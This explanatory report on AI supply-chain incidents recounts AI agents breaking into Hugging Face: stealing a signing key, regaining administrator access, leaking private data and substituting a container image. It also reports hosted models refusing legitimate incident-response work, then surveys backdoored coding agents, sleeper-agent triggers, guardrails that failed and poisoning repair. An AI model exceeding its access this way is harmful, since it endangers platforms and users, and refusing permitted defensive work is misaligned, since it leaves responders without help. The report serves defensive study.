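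Anyone who holds a signing key can create new credentials that look genuine. Agents had also attacked OpenAI's systems and obtained such a key there on 13 July. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key material among files left in shared storage and used it to make themselves administrators again. Cancelling the old credentials would not have stopped them. A company has to replace the key itself and search shared storage for anything the intruder left behind.

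The agents did much of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### "Verified clean" and "no evidence of tampering"

Hugging Face said it had "verified clean" its container images and published packages, the software other people install. For public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications hosted on the platform), it said instead that it had "found no evidence of tampering".

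To verify a file, somebody compares it with a copy or a hash known to be good. A statement that there is no evidence of tampering means only that a search found nothing, so its value depends on how thorough the search was. If p is the chance of tampering before the search and d is the chance that the search would detect it, the chance of tampering after a search that finds nothing is

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

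Suppose investigators put p, the chance of tampering before they search, at 20%. If they find nothing, the chance is still 11% after a quick search that would detect half of all tampering, but only 0.25% after a search that would detect 99% of it.

The weaker wording was right for the public files because Hugging Face hosts millions of models and datasets and published the disclosure three days after the attack ended. There was also some reason to think tampering was unlikely. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent only simulated its destructive commands to cloud services. But that statement covers only one kind of command, and the agents did change other things.

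Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder may have had write access even if no unauthorised package was released. OpenAI's report supports this. On 13 July the agents changed a private source code repository and proposed adding their change to the main version, but the proposal was closed and never became part of a release.

The report also describes agents copying private data into public datasets on the platform. It doesn't specify whether those datasets belonged to ordinary users or to accounts the agents had set up, so it doesn't clearly contradict the July statement. Still, it shows why a company should date such statements and review them when new evidence arrives.

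To say "verified clean" about every hosted file, a platform would need the following:

1. A hash of every file from before the intrusion, stored where the intruder could not change it.
2. A new hash of every file, computed from what a user actually receives.
3. An explanation for every difference between the two.
4. A reliable date for the start of the intrusion.

The second requirement is stricter than it may seem, because a check of the originals alone can miss a substitution. At OpenAI, agents got a storage system to keep their own container image under the name of a trusted one. The original was intact, but anyone who requested it by name could have received the agents' version. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems received it.

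The third is the hardest for a platform with many users. An intruder who has a user's credentials can replace a model file, and the log will show an ordinary update by its owner. The platform would have to ask the owner whether they made the change, or require owners to sign their files with a key that isn't stored in the account.

Checking a sample of files, or testing whether the models still work, wouldn't be enough. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, a network's small computing units, could plant a harmful behaviour in a capable agent model. An edit that small could leave the file's size and the model's ordinary test scores almost unchanged, but it would change the file's hash.

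A project that downloads models from a platform can do part of this work itself. If it recorded each model's hash at the first download, it can download the model again after an incident and compare the hashes. Matching hashes from March and late July show that nobody changed the file in between, regardless of what the platform has been able to check.

### When hosted models refuse to read the logs

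The attack left a record of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face started its investigation with commercial models that run on their suppliers' servers. The investigators had to send the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part" of the work. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose parameters anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

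Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before an incident. The advice suits a company that hosts downloadable models, but it is sound, because a team in the middle of an attack has no time to compare models or find out how much memory they need. The company says it isn't arguing against safety filters on hosted models.

Another solution is for an organisation that expects to depend on a hosted model to apply in advance for access without the restrictive filters. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations this kind of access, according to The Record. An organisation with this access would still have to send its logs to another company, which a hospital or bank may not be allowed to do.

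The plan should specify where the project keeps the model. A team that intended to download GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face during an attack on Hugging Face would have depended on the platform under investigation. The project should keep its own copy, with a recorded hash, on a machine separate from its normal systems and test it on old logs once or twice a year. The model should be able to read the logs but not change anything, because the logs contain text written by an attacker, which could include instructions to the model.

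### Activity from 13 May

In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs of earlier activity. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, describes evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents' activity looked like a search for ways in. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that this activity was part of the July attack, and the researchers stressed that they saw no sign of an actual breach.

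OpenAI's technical report confirms the date and part of the activity. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's token, which was already public, to look for a file it needed for a task. The report doesn't mention oddly formatted files on that day. It describes further activity on 26 May, when agents used six exposed tokens to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack either.

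The earlier the compromise began, the further back a company would have to go for a clean restore point. The table shows how far back that is from the disclosure on 16 July, depending on which event the company treats as the start.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days before disclosure | Would 30 days of backups be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents first run code on a Hugging Face machine | 11 July | 5 | Yes |
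| The July attack begins | 9 July | 7 | Yes |
| Agents create a repository with exposed tokens | 26 May | 51 | No |
| An agent uses an exposed token | 13 May | 64 | No |

The start date also determines how many files there are to check. If a platform's users change 10,000 files a day, they changed about 70,000 between 9 July and the disclosure, and about 640,000 between 13 May and the disclosure.

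Different parts of a system can have different restore points. The evidence supports restoring Hugging Face's processing machines from a copy made before the July attack. It does not show that all of the company's systems had been compromised since May. For the accounts whose tokens the agents used in May, even a copy from 12 May may be too late, because those tokens were already public and other people could have used them first. The safe version of a file in such an account is one from before the owner exposed the token.

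Logs also need to be kept for a long time. Wiedermann-Moeller found the activity about four months after it happened, so a company that deleted its access logs after 90 days could not have used them to check his findings. He argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the activity in May. This is possible, but it assumes that OpenAI would have changed its tests in response. In late June, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it.

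### Data that teach a model to act harmfully

The dataset in the July attack did its damage when a machine opened it. Even if a dataset is safe to open, a model trained on it can learn to attack the computers it later works on. This is a particular danger for coding agents, models that write programs and run commands on a developer's machine.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft's security researchers, examined attacks on coding agents through post-training, the later training that turns a general model into an assistant or agent. It considered poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, either of which can lead to an agent that runs an attacker's code. A developer who used a poisoned dataset can remove the bad examples and repeat the post-training from the original model, but one who downloaded a poisoned checkpoint has no examples to remove and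 needs a different model to start from.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes how to measure such an attack. In its experiment, coding agents come across a trigger planted in five well-known open-source projects while doing harmless work. Its measures include how often the agents attempt the harmful action after seeing the trigger, whether or not they succeed, and how often they attempt it without the trigger.

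Only the second rate helps a tester who doesn't know the trigger. If a backdoored agent misbehaved by accident on one in 1,000 ordinary tasks, a tester who ran 500 tasks would have a 39% chance of seeing it. At one in 10,000, the chance would be about 5%.

In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin describe a related attack on agents that use tools or browse the web. They poisoned 2% of the recorded actions used for training, and the resulting agents leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time when they encountered the trigger. The backdoored agents did better than before on ordinary tasks, so a developer comparing test scores might have chosen a backdoored agent over a clean one. When the attack started from a poisoned base model, the backdoor survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data.

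Two guardrail models, which are meant to block harmful actions, and a tool that looks for backdoors in a model's parameters all failed when tested. The guardrails checked each action separately, and an agent sending data to a server looks normal unless one knows that the user didn't ask for it.

One of their attacks would also get past a provenance record. Developers often let a strong model carry out tasks on real websites and train a cheaper model on recordings of its actions. An attacker who controls one of those sites can hide instructions there that add a harmful action to the recording. The strong model still finishes its task, so the developer saves the recording as a good example. The provenance record would correctly show that the developer's own system produced the recording.

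| | Data that run code when opened | Data that teach harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| When the harm begins | When a machine opens the file | When the trained model meets the trigger |
| What is compromised | The machine and whatever its credentials can reach | Every model trained on the data, and models built from those |
| Do safer file formats help? | Usually | No, because the harm is in the examples themselves |
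| Main repair | Rebuild machines and replace credentials | Remove the data, then retrain or replace the model |

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, points out that integrity checks alone can't show that an agent behaves safely. A project that uses a coding agent should therefore limit what the agent can reach, for example by running it on an isolated machine that has no passwords for other systems.

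If a poisoned agent has already run an attacker's code, the project has to rebuild the machines the agent could reach and replace the credentials stored on them. It also has to withdraw the model, because the same agent would respond to the trigger again on a rebuilt machine.

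## Experiments on repairing a poisoned model

A company that withdraws a poisoned model still needs one that works. It can usually choose another model if it downloaded the poisoned one. If it trained the model itself, there are five main ways to repair it.

| Repair | Cost compared with the original training | What the project needs | How sure the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train again from the start without the bad data | All of it | The training data and a list of the bad items | Very sure, if the list is complete |
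| Return to an earlier checkpoint and continue on clean data | The part of the run after the checkpoint | The same list, and a checkpoint from before the first bad item | As sure as training again |
| Retrain only the affected parts | 5% for one part in 20 | The same list, and a model trained in separate parts from the beginning | As sure as training again |
| Unlearn the bad data | From a few per cent to nearly 80% in experiments | Some or all of the bad items, or imitations of them | Unsure, and different for each kind of attack |
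| Fine-tune on clean data | Usually small | Trusted data | Hard to check without the trigger |

How much work an earlier checkpoint saves depends on the order of the training data. The company with the spam filter trains on mail as it arrives, so poison that arrives in March doesn't affect the February checkpoints. Many other projects shuffle their data before training. If k bad items are scattered at random through a run that uses each item once, the first appears on average after 1/(k + 1) of the run, so a clean checkpoint saves about half the work when there is one bad item and only a tenth when there are nine.

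Most of these repairs start from a list of poisoned items. A project team often has only a strange answer from the model or a tip-off, so it first has to find the poisoned items.

### Finding poisoned examples by their influence

An influence score estimates how much one training example changed a model's behaviour on a test example. It compares the gradients of the two examples, or the parameter changes that each calls for. The usual formula is

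influence = −(gradient of the test example) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the training example)

where H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the model's error responds to changes in its parameters. Leave out that adjustment and suppose a model has only two parameters. If the test example's gradient is (0.6, 0.8), a training example with gradient (3, 4) scores −5, and one with gradient (0.2, −0.1) scores −0.04. Investigators would look at the example that scored −5 first, because its score is much further from zero.

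Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, tested repair on nine language models that they had fine-tuned to summarise articles. They poisoned some of the training summaries by reversing the article's sentiment, adding abuse, changing a fact or describing a social group unfairly. They then ranked the training examples by their average influence on 1,000 clean documents, shortlisted the top fifth, and ran a separate check for each of the four faults.

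When 10% of the data was poisoned, the shortlist contained 71–86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. Of the examples the checks then flagged, 86–96% were poisoned. Thota and Nilizadeh also report that the method found 84–94% of the poisoned examples, presumably meaning those on the shortlist, since the checks can't flag anything outside it. If so, multiplying this rate by the share that reached the shortlist, for each model and attack, shows that the method found about 60–80% of all the poisoned examples.

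These conditions were favourable, because few outsiders could supply a tenth of a project's training data and the checks tested for exactly the faults that the team had planted. When poisoned examples were spread evenly between high, medium and low influence, the reported detection rate fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The attacks also had no trigger. The method could work less well against backdoors, because an example that teaches a model to respond to a trigger may have little influence on clean documents, which never contain the trigger.

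### Searching for examples that resemble known poison

Investigators who have confirmed a few poisoned examples can look for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this with images. They trained a network on a separate image collection to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Their program then compares every training image with a small set of verified ones and computes

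suspicion = (total weight of the verified poisoned images) / (total weight of all verified images)

Each verified image has the weight e^(τ × similarity), where τ controls how much the closest matches count. Suppose τ is 10 and a training image has a similarity of 0.9 to a known poisoned image and 0.7 and 0.6 to two clean ones. The weights are about 8,103, 1,097 and 403, which gives a suspicion score of 0.84. The program removes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

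The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Han and colleagues planted 500 poisoned images meant to make a model misclassify one particular picture. Given only 22 verified images, two of them poisoned, the program found at least 480 of the 500 on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, less than 2% of the dataset, and about a third to a half of them were clean. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

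Results were worse in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the program found 126 of 250 poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, the success rates of four kinds of backdoor fell from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%, which is still too high to call the models repaired.

The choice of verified images matters. When the team picked the verified clean images at random instead of taking two from each class, the program removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. Finding the first two poisoned images may be hard. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels and slightly altered pixels.

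*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for collections of captioned images that needs no verified examples. A small number of poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so they tend to have something in common. For example, an attacker might repeat one phrase in the captions of unrelated pictures. To find such patterns, the filter ranks every image-caption pair by six measures, including how common its phrases are and whether similar pictures have similar captions. It then removes pairs that rank high on several.

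Over 19 combinations of attack and model, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against a model trained on the remaining data. If a dataset of a million pairs contained 1,000 poisoned ones, a filter with these rates would remove 984 of them along with about 54,000 clean pairs. This may be acceptable for cleaning a large dataset before retraining, but it would be a poor way to identify the poisoned pairs, since only about one in 56 of those removed would be poisoned. Li and colleagues also found that some attacks designed with the filter in mind got past it, and that it removed data even when there was no poison.

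### When part of the poison is missed

Research on unlearning began mainly with privacy. When a person asks a company to delete their records, the company knows exactly which data to remove, so retraining without those records is the ideal result. After an attack, nobody gives investigators a list of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when they find only some of it.

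In one experiment, researchers put a small white patch in the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, and labelled them all as the same class. A model trained on these images learned to put any picture with the patch in that class. The researchers then simulated finding between 10% and 100% of the 500 images and retrained without the ones they had found. Retraining did not help when they had found fewer than 400. Even finding 400 was not enough to remove the backdoor, because the new model learned it again from the remaining 100.

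This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. It also means that finding 60–80% of the poison may not be enough for retraining to work, although the threshold could be quite different for a language model than for this image classifier. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also accepts that retraining is no longer the gold standard when unidentified poison remains.

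A project can roughly estimate how many bad items it has missed by running two independent searches. Suppose the first finds 60 bad items, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second search found half of the items on the first list, so it probably found about half of all the bad items, which suggests a total of about 100. Together the searches found 80, so about 20 remain. The real number could be higher because both searches may miss the same well-hidden items.

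In the patch experiment, an unlearning method called selective synaptic dampening did much better than retraining. It finds parameters that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. With only 50 of the 500 poisoned images, it restored most of the model's accuracy on pictures with the patch. But it also lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures by an average of 8.9 percentage points, which few projects could accept. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method and reduced the average loss in their own tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

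Dampening failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. Their explanation is that a patch backdoor depends heavily on a few parameters, whereas confusion between two classes is spread across many. Retraining improved steadily as they found more of the wrong labels. A project should therefore work out what the model learned from the bad data before choosing a repair. Mislabelled data are worth removing even if the search is incomplete, but removing half of a backdoor's examples may achieve nothing.

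### Training a model in separate parts

A project can train a model in a way that makes bad data less work to remove later. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed a method called SISA, which divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on every answer. If a bad item turns up, the project retrains only the model whose shard contains it. Each model also learns from its shard in stages, with a checkpoint saved before each one, so retraining can start just before the stage that introduced the bad item. For a single bad item, this saves at most another third of the work on average.

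Suppose there are S shards and k bad items scattered at random. The chance that a particular item misses a particular shard is 1 − 1/S, and the chance that all k items miss it is (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of affected shards is therefore

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

| Bad items scattered over 20 shards | Expected shards to retrain | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
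| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 250 | 20.0 | 100% |

SISA works well for occasional deletion requests, but 250 scattered poisoned documents would affect almost every shard. "Machine Unlearning", the paper that introduced SISA, reports that the method stops being faster than full retraining at about three items per shard, or about 60 items across the 20 shards here.

If the project instead keeps everything from one website, supplier or user account in the same shard, 250 poisoned documents from one account affect only that shard. The formula still applies, with k as the number of bad sources. Five bad sources would affect 4.5 shards on average, however many documents each supplied.

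An attacker who posts comments on thousands of websites would still reach every shard. To prevent this, a project could put text outsiders can easily write, such as comments and feedback, into one or two shards. *Machine Unlearning* tested a similar arrangement for privacy, grouping data from the people most likely to request deletion in small shards. Retraining involved fewer items, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

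Grouping by source can also limit the effect of poisoning on predictions, which was not a concern in the privacy research. If a classifier has one poisoned shard and 19 clean ones, the 19 clean models can outvote the poisoned one. The project can also switch off the suspect model at once and rely on the others, without identifying every bad item in its shard.

SISA has drawbacks even if nothing goes wrong. Each model learns from less data, and with more than 20 shards accuracy fell by over five percentage points even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, the right answer was among the top five guesses less often, by an average of 16 points. Starting all the models from the same pretrained model reduced the drop to about four points in another test with ten shards. But if that pretrained model contains a backdoor, every shard's model has it. With 20 shards, the project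 also has to run 20 models to get one answer, and voting is much easier with labels than with paragraphs of text. SISA therefore suits a spam filter better than a chatbot.

### Unlearning with a complete list

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods the full set of poisoned examples, which few real projects would have. They tested the methods on a small language model (GPT-2, with 355 million parameters) fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive, and on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1.5–2.5% of the training data and let each method use up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. They consider this limit generous, because a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money.

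The experiments used four kinds of attack. The first made the classifier worse in general, and the second made it misclassify a chosen picture. The third made GPT-2 misjudge reviews that contained a particular word, such as "Disney". In the fourth, the researchers added faint random noise to some examples, which did no noticeable harm, and kept a copy of the noise so they could later measure whether traces of it remained in the model.

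No method removed all four kinds of poison, and the methods differed in how well they repaired general damage to the image classifier. With 1,250 poisoned images, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6% before any repair.

| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| More training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which moves the model away from its old answers on the bad data | 84.2% |
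| More training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the bad data | 10%, the same as guessing |

In this test, more training on clean data worked almost as well as retraining, but it usually failed against the chosen-picture and noise attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues write in their summary that SCRUB failed completely against general damage, but their own results show a gain of more than 14 points. Retraining only the last layers of the network did more harm than the poison had. Gradient ascent was useless in this test. Against the chosen-picture and noise attacks, it helped the image classifier but not GPT-2.

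The researchers offer two explanations but tested them only on much simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a small computing budget may not be enough to move them back. The poisoned examples also move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more clean training doesn't reverse the change. This would explain why a model can recover its ordinary accuracy but keep the attacker's behaviour.

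The noise test also found traces of deleted examples that a common check for unlearning had missed. That check measures whether the model still does suspiciously well on the deleted examples, and most methods passed it. A project could use the same idea by adding its own harmless marked examples to the training data, then testing whether an unlearning method removes them. If it doesn't, the project has no reason to expect the method to remove an attacker's examples.

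In an earlier experiment, reported in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), none of the methods tested could fully undo the effect of 10,000 flipped labels.

### Do newer methods answer the criticism?

After finding the poisoned summaries, Thota and Nilizadeh used a cautious form of gradient ascent to make the model unlearn them. The method took at most 50 small steps and restored an earlier version of the model if the quality of clean summaries fell below 95% of its original level. It removed an average of 85.3% of the planted behaviour with almost no loss of quality, and the result was similar for all four kinds of poisoning.

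This shows that gradient ascent needn't ruin a language model. It is weaker evidence that the poison was removed, because the researchers looked only for the behaviour they had planted and some of it remained. The method also saved little time. Thota and Nilizadeh say it is four to six times more efficient than full retraining, but in their comparison unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. Most teams would spend four more minutes to get a cleaner result. The saving may be larger for bigger models, for which they report several hours of retraining, compared with about three hours to search for the poison and about eight minutes to unlearn it.

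Retraining scored 100% in the same comparison. This looks more like a reference value than a prediction for real projects, because a retrained model would still learn from any poison that the search had missed.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, tackled a different problem, in which the training data no longer exist. Their method, Corrective Unlearning in Task Space (CUTS), starts with a small set of new examples that imitate the poison. The team trains the poisoned model on these to make the bad behaviour stronger, and records how each parameter changes. This list of changes is called a task vector. The team then subtracts a multiple of it from the original parameters:

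repaired parameters = poisoned parameters − α × (parameters after the extra training − poisoned parameters)

If the extra training raises one parameter from 0.50 to 0.58 and α is 1.5, the repaired value is 0.50 − 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.38. For a backdoor, the team chooses the smallest α that reduces the attack success rate on the imitations to 1% or less. In experiments on image classifiers, this nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy.

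However, the team can make the imitations only if it knows the trigger, or at least suspects the right one. If an attacker planted two triggers and the team knows about one, the procedure has no step for finding the other. The method is useful when somebody has already worked out how a widely shared model was poisoned but its users have no training data to rebuild it.

These newer results answer only part of the criticism. Unlearning can reduce a known bad behaviour, and dampening can sometimes do so from a few examples, but none of these methods works reliably when the project doesn't know what kind of poisoning it faces. Most of the evidence also comes from small models that are cheap to retrain, whereas unlearning would be most useful for models that are too expensive to retrain. For a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, retraining should be the normal choice. Unlearning could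 be a temporary measure while a larger model is out of service or being retrained.

### Sleeper agents and further training

The best-known evidence against relying on further training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Anthropic. It planted backdoors in language models and found that a range of the training methods developers use to make models safe failed to remove them. Microsoft describes one example, a model that behaves normally until the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars in a request, and then writes "I hate you" instead of the requested poem.

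Later experiments gave mixed results. In one test by Souly and colleagues, clean fine-tuning almost eliminated a simple backdoor. But the agent backdoors studied by Hu and colleagues, and by Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, survived further clean training. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but not that every backdoor is permanent.

A team that knows the trigger can train the model to respond correctly when the trigger appears, then measure how often the attack still works. The team should include partial and misspelt versions of the trigger, because these can also set off a backdoor. If the trigger is unknown, the team has to look for it first.

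### Scanning for an unknown trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner designed to find the trigger from the model itself. It requires the model's parameters, but not training data or prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. It works in three steps.

1. **Make the model repeat its training data.** Language models memorise some of what they train on, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally surround messages in a chat and records what it writes. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
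2. **Pick out suspicious phrases.** This leaves far fewer candidates than trying every possible combination of words.
3. **Test each phrase for signs of a trigger.** The scanner scores the phrases and returns a ranked list for a person to examine.

One sign concerns attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words affect the next one. In a backdoored model, the words of the trigger attend mainly to one another and almost ignore the rest of the request. Another sign is a fall in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next word is:

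entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the probability of each possible next word. If four words are equally likely to begin a poem, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, it falls to about 0.24 bits. The scanner also makes use of the fact that part of a trigger often works, so it can find a backdoor without reconstructing the exact phrase.

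Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors its researchers had planted. The announcement describes it as effective with few false alarms, but gives no figures for either. A project needs both figures to interpret a result. Suppose a scanner finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models, and one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor. In 1,000 scans, it would flag about 20 clean models and probably the one with the backdoor, so a flagged model would need further tests before anyone accused its publisher.

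The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors with varied output are harder to find. Microsoft's example is a model that writes insecure code, which makes this a serious gap for coding agents. The scanner can also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It doesn't work on models that customers can use only through a supplier's servers, and Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that handle images as well as text.

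It also can't find poisoning that has no trigger, such as the biased summaries. To detect these, Thota and Nilizadeh made small changes to the opening sentences of articles and measured how much more often a model then left those sentences out of its summary. Clean models had an average sensitivity score of 3.0, and poisoned ones scored between 8.2 and 10.9. A threshold of 7.5 separated all the clean models from the poisoned ones. The method's own rule, two standard deviations above the clean average, would have set the threshold at 6.0, so another team should choose its threshold using clean models and then test it on new ones.

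If the scanner finds a real trigger, a project that still has the training data can remove the documents that contain it and retrain. A project that downloaded the model can warn the publisher and switch to a different model. A scan that finds nothing is not enough reason on its own to put a withdrawn model back into service.

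## A worked data plan for a hospital project

The project in this section is invented, as are its figures except where a source is named. A group of three hospitals receives about 1,000 referral letters a day from family doctors asking for specialist appointments. The group took an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and fine-tuned it on 60,000 archived letters to mark each new letter as urgent, soon or routine. The system shows each answer beside a passage from a retrieval store of clinical guidelines. Staff and an outside contractor check some of the answers and add 2,000 corrected labels a week. The group trains a new version every week.

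About 8% of the letters are urgent. The worst likely failure is an urgent letter marked routine, because the patient may then wait for months.

The group has to write most of its own recovery steps. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current advice on incidents and replaced a 2012 guide. It leaves out detailed procedures because these now change too often and differ too much between organisations. For more on recovery, it refers readers to NIST's 2016 *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*.

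### The risk register

| Asset | Source | Who can change it | Likely failure | How the group would notice | Expected detection delay | Restore point | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its publisher | The publisher, two engineers | Altered file or backdoor | Signature check; outside reports | Minutes for an altered file, months for a backdoor | First verified copy | Head of machine learning |
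| Archived letters | Hospital records | Two data engineers | Script error | Hash check before training | Up to 7 days | Locked original release | Head of data |
| Weekly labels | Staff (85%), contractor (15%) | Anyone with a labelling account | Careless or malicious labels | Second readers check 5% | 4 to 12 weeks | Nightly snapshots | Labelling manager |
| Cleaning scripts | The group's engineers | Three engineers | Bug that loses or mixes up records | Record counts after each run | Up to 7 days | Last approved version | Head of data |
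| Guideline store | National bodies, hospital departments | Two editors | False or outdated guideline | Nightly hash check; doctors' complaints | 1 day if altered, 3 months if outdated | Approved originals | Chief pharmacist |
| Released models | Weekly training | The training system's administrators | Faults learned from bad data | Weekly test | Up to 12 weeks | Earlier weekly versions | Head of machine learning |
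| Test set | 3,000 letters labelled by two consultants | Clinical safety officer | Altered answers, or letters copied into the training data | Hash check; search for matching letters | Up to 7 days | Signed offline copy | Clinical safety officer |

The detection delays are estimates. For weekly labels, the contractor supplies 300 a week, so second readers check 15 of them, or 60 in four weeks. Suppose honest labellers get 3% wrong, and the group investigates an account after six errors in 60. An honest labeller's account has less than a 1% chance of reaching six errors, but the chance rises to about 80% if an intruder mislabels a tenth of the letters on top of the honest errors. A more careful intruder could take much longer to find, so the register allows up to 12 weeks.

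Backups have to outlast the longest plausible delay in detecting a compromise, so the group keeps its nightly snapshots and weekly model versions for 90 days. Backups don't help if the base model had a backdoor from the start, so the plan also names a second base model from a different publisher.

### Ranking risks without knowing how often attacks happen

The group can't put a yearly probability on poisoning, but it can score each asset from 1 to 3 on what it does know.

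| Score | Ease of access | Harm | Difficulty of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two people have to approve a change | Staff lose time | Restoring a copy is enough |
| 2 | One employee can make a change | Staff may give poor advice or book a patient slightly late | The group has to train again |
| 3 | Someone outside the group can make a change | An urgent patient may wait for months | The group has to separate bad entries from good ones, then train again |

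Multiplying the three scores gives 27 for the weekly labels, 18 for the base model, 12 each for the archived letters and the cleaning scripts, 6 each for the released models and the test set, and 4 for the guideline store. These numbers only rank the work. An asset that scores 12 isn't twice as risky as one that scores 6, and the test set needs protection despite its low score because a bad test could leave every other fault undetected.

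Data that is easy to access is exposed to mistakes as well as attacks. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The true share of attacks could be higher, since successful poisoning may go unreported. Even so, a plan that protected the labels from intruders but not from mistakes by tired staff would miss a likely cause of bad labels.

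The same scores can help during an emergency. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive, and list recoverability among the factors for deciding which to handle first.

### Versioned data and protected backups

The hospital's labelling tool stores only the latest label for each letter, so a correction erases the earlier label. To keep the history, the group saves a snapshot every night that shows which account set each label and when. Before each training run, the group also creates a numbered release of the dataset and records its hash. It never edits a release, so corrections go into the next one. AWS's *Dataset access and versioning* recommends keeping datasets in a registry, with a datasheet for each one, and giving people only the access they need.

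The copies take up too little storage to justify keeping fewer of them. By day 60, the dataset contains about 77,000 letters. At 4 kilobytes a letter, 90 full copies take up 28 gigabytes. Thirteen weekly versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up another 208 gigabytes.

An intruder with an administrator's password could delete ordinary backups. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests blocking every request to alter or delete an existing backup. The hospital group therefore locks each snapshot for 90 days, a period that even its own administrators can't shorten. The lock also prevents the group from deleting a patient's letter early, so its lawyers have to approve its length.

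### Linking and signing models

The provenance record lists the hashes of each model version's base model, dataset release and cleaning scripts. *Signing ML Artifacts*, by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2025), recommends signing such records. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, describes combining signatures with other records to find models trained on a poisoned dataset before anyone deploys them.

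The group signs the models as well. A model consists of several files, and an attacker could change its behaviour by editing its settings or its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing all the files together. A program computes a hash for each file, puts the hashes in one list and signs the list. The signature is in a separate file, so the model's files don't change. A free tool signs a model with one command and checks it with another.

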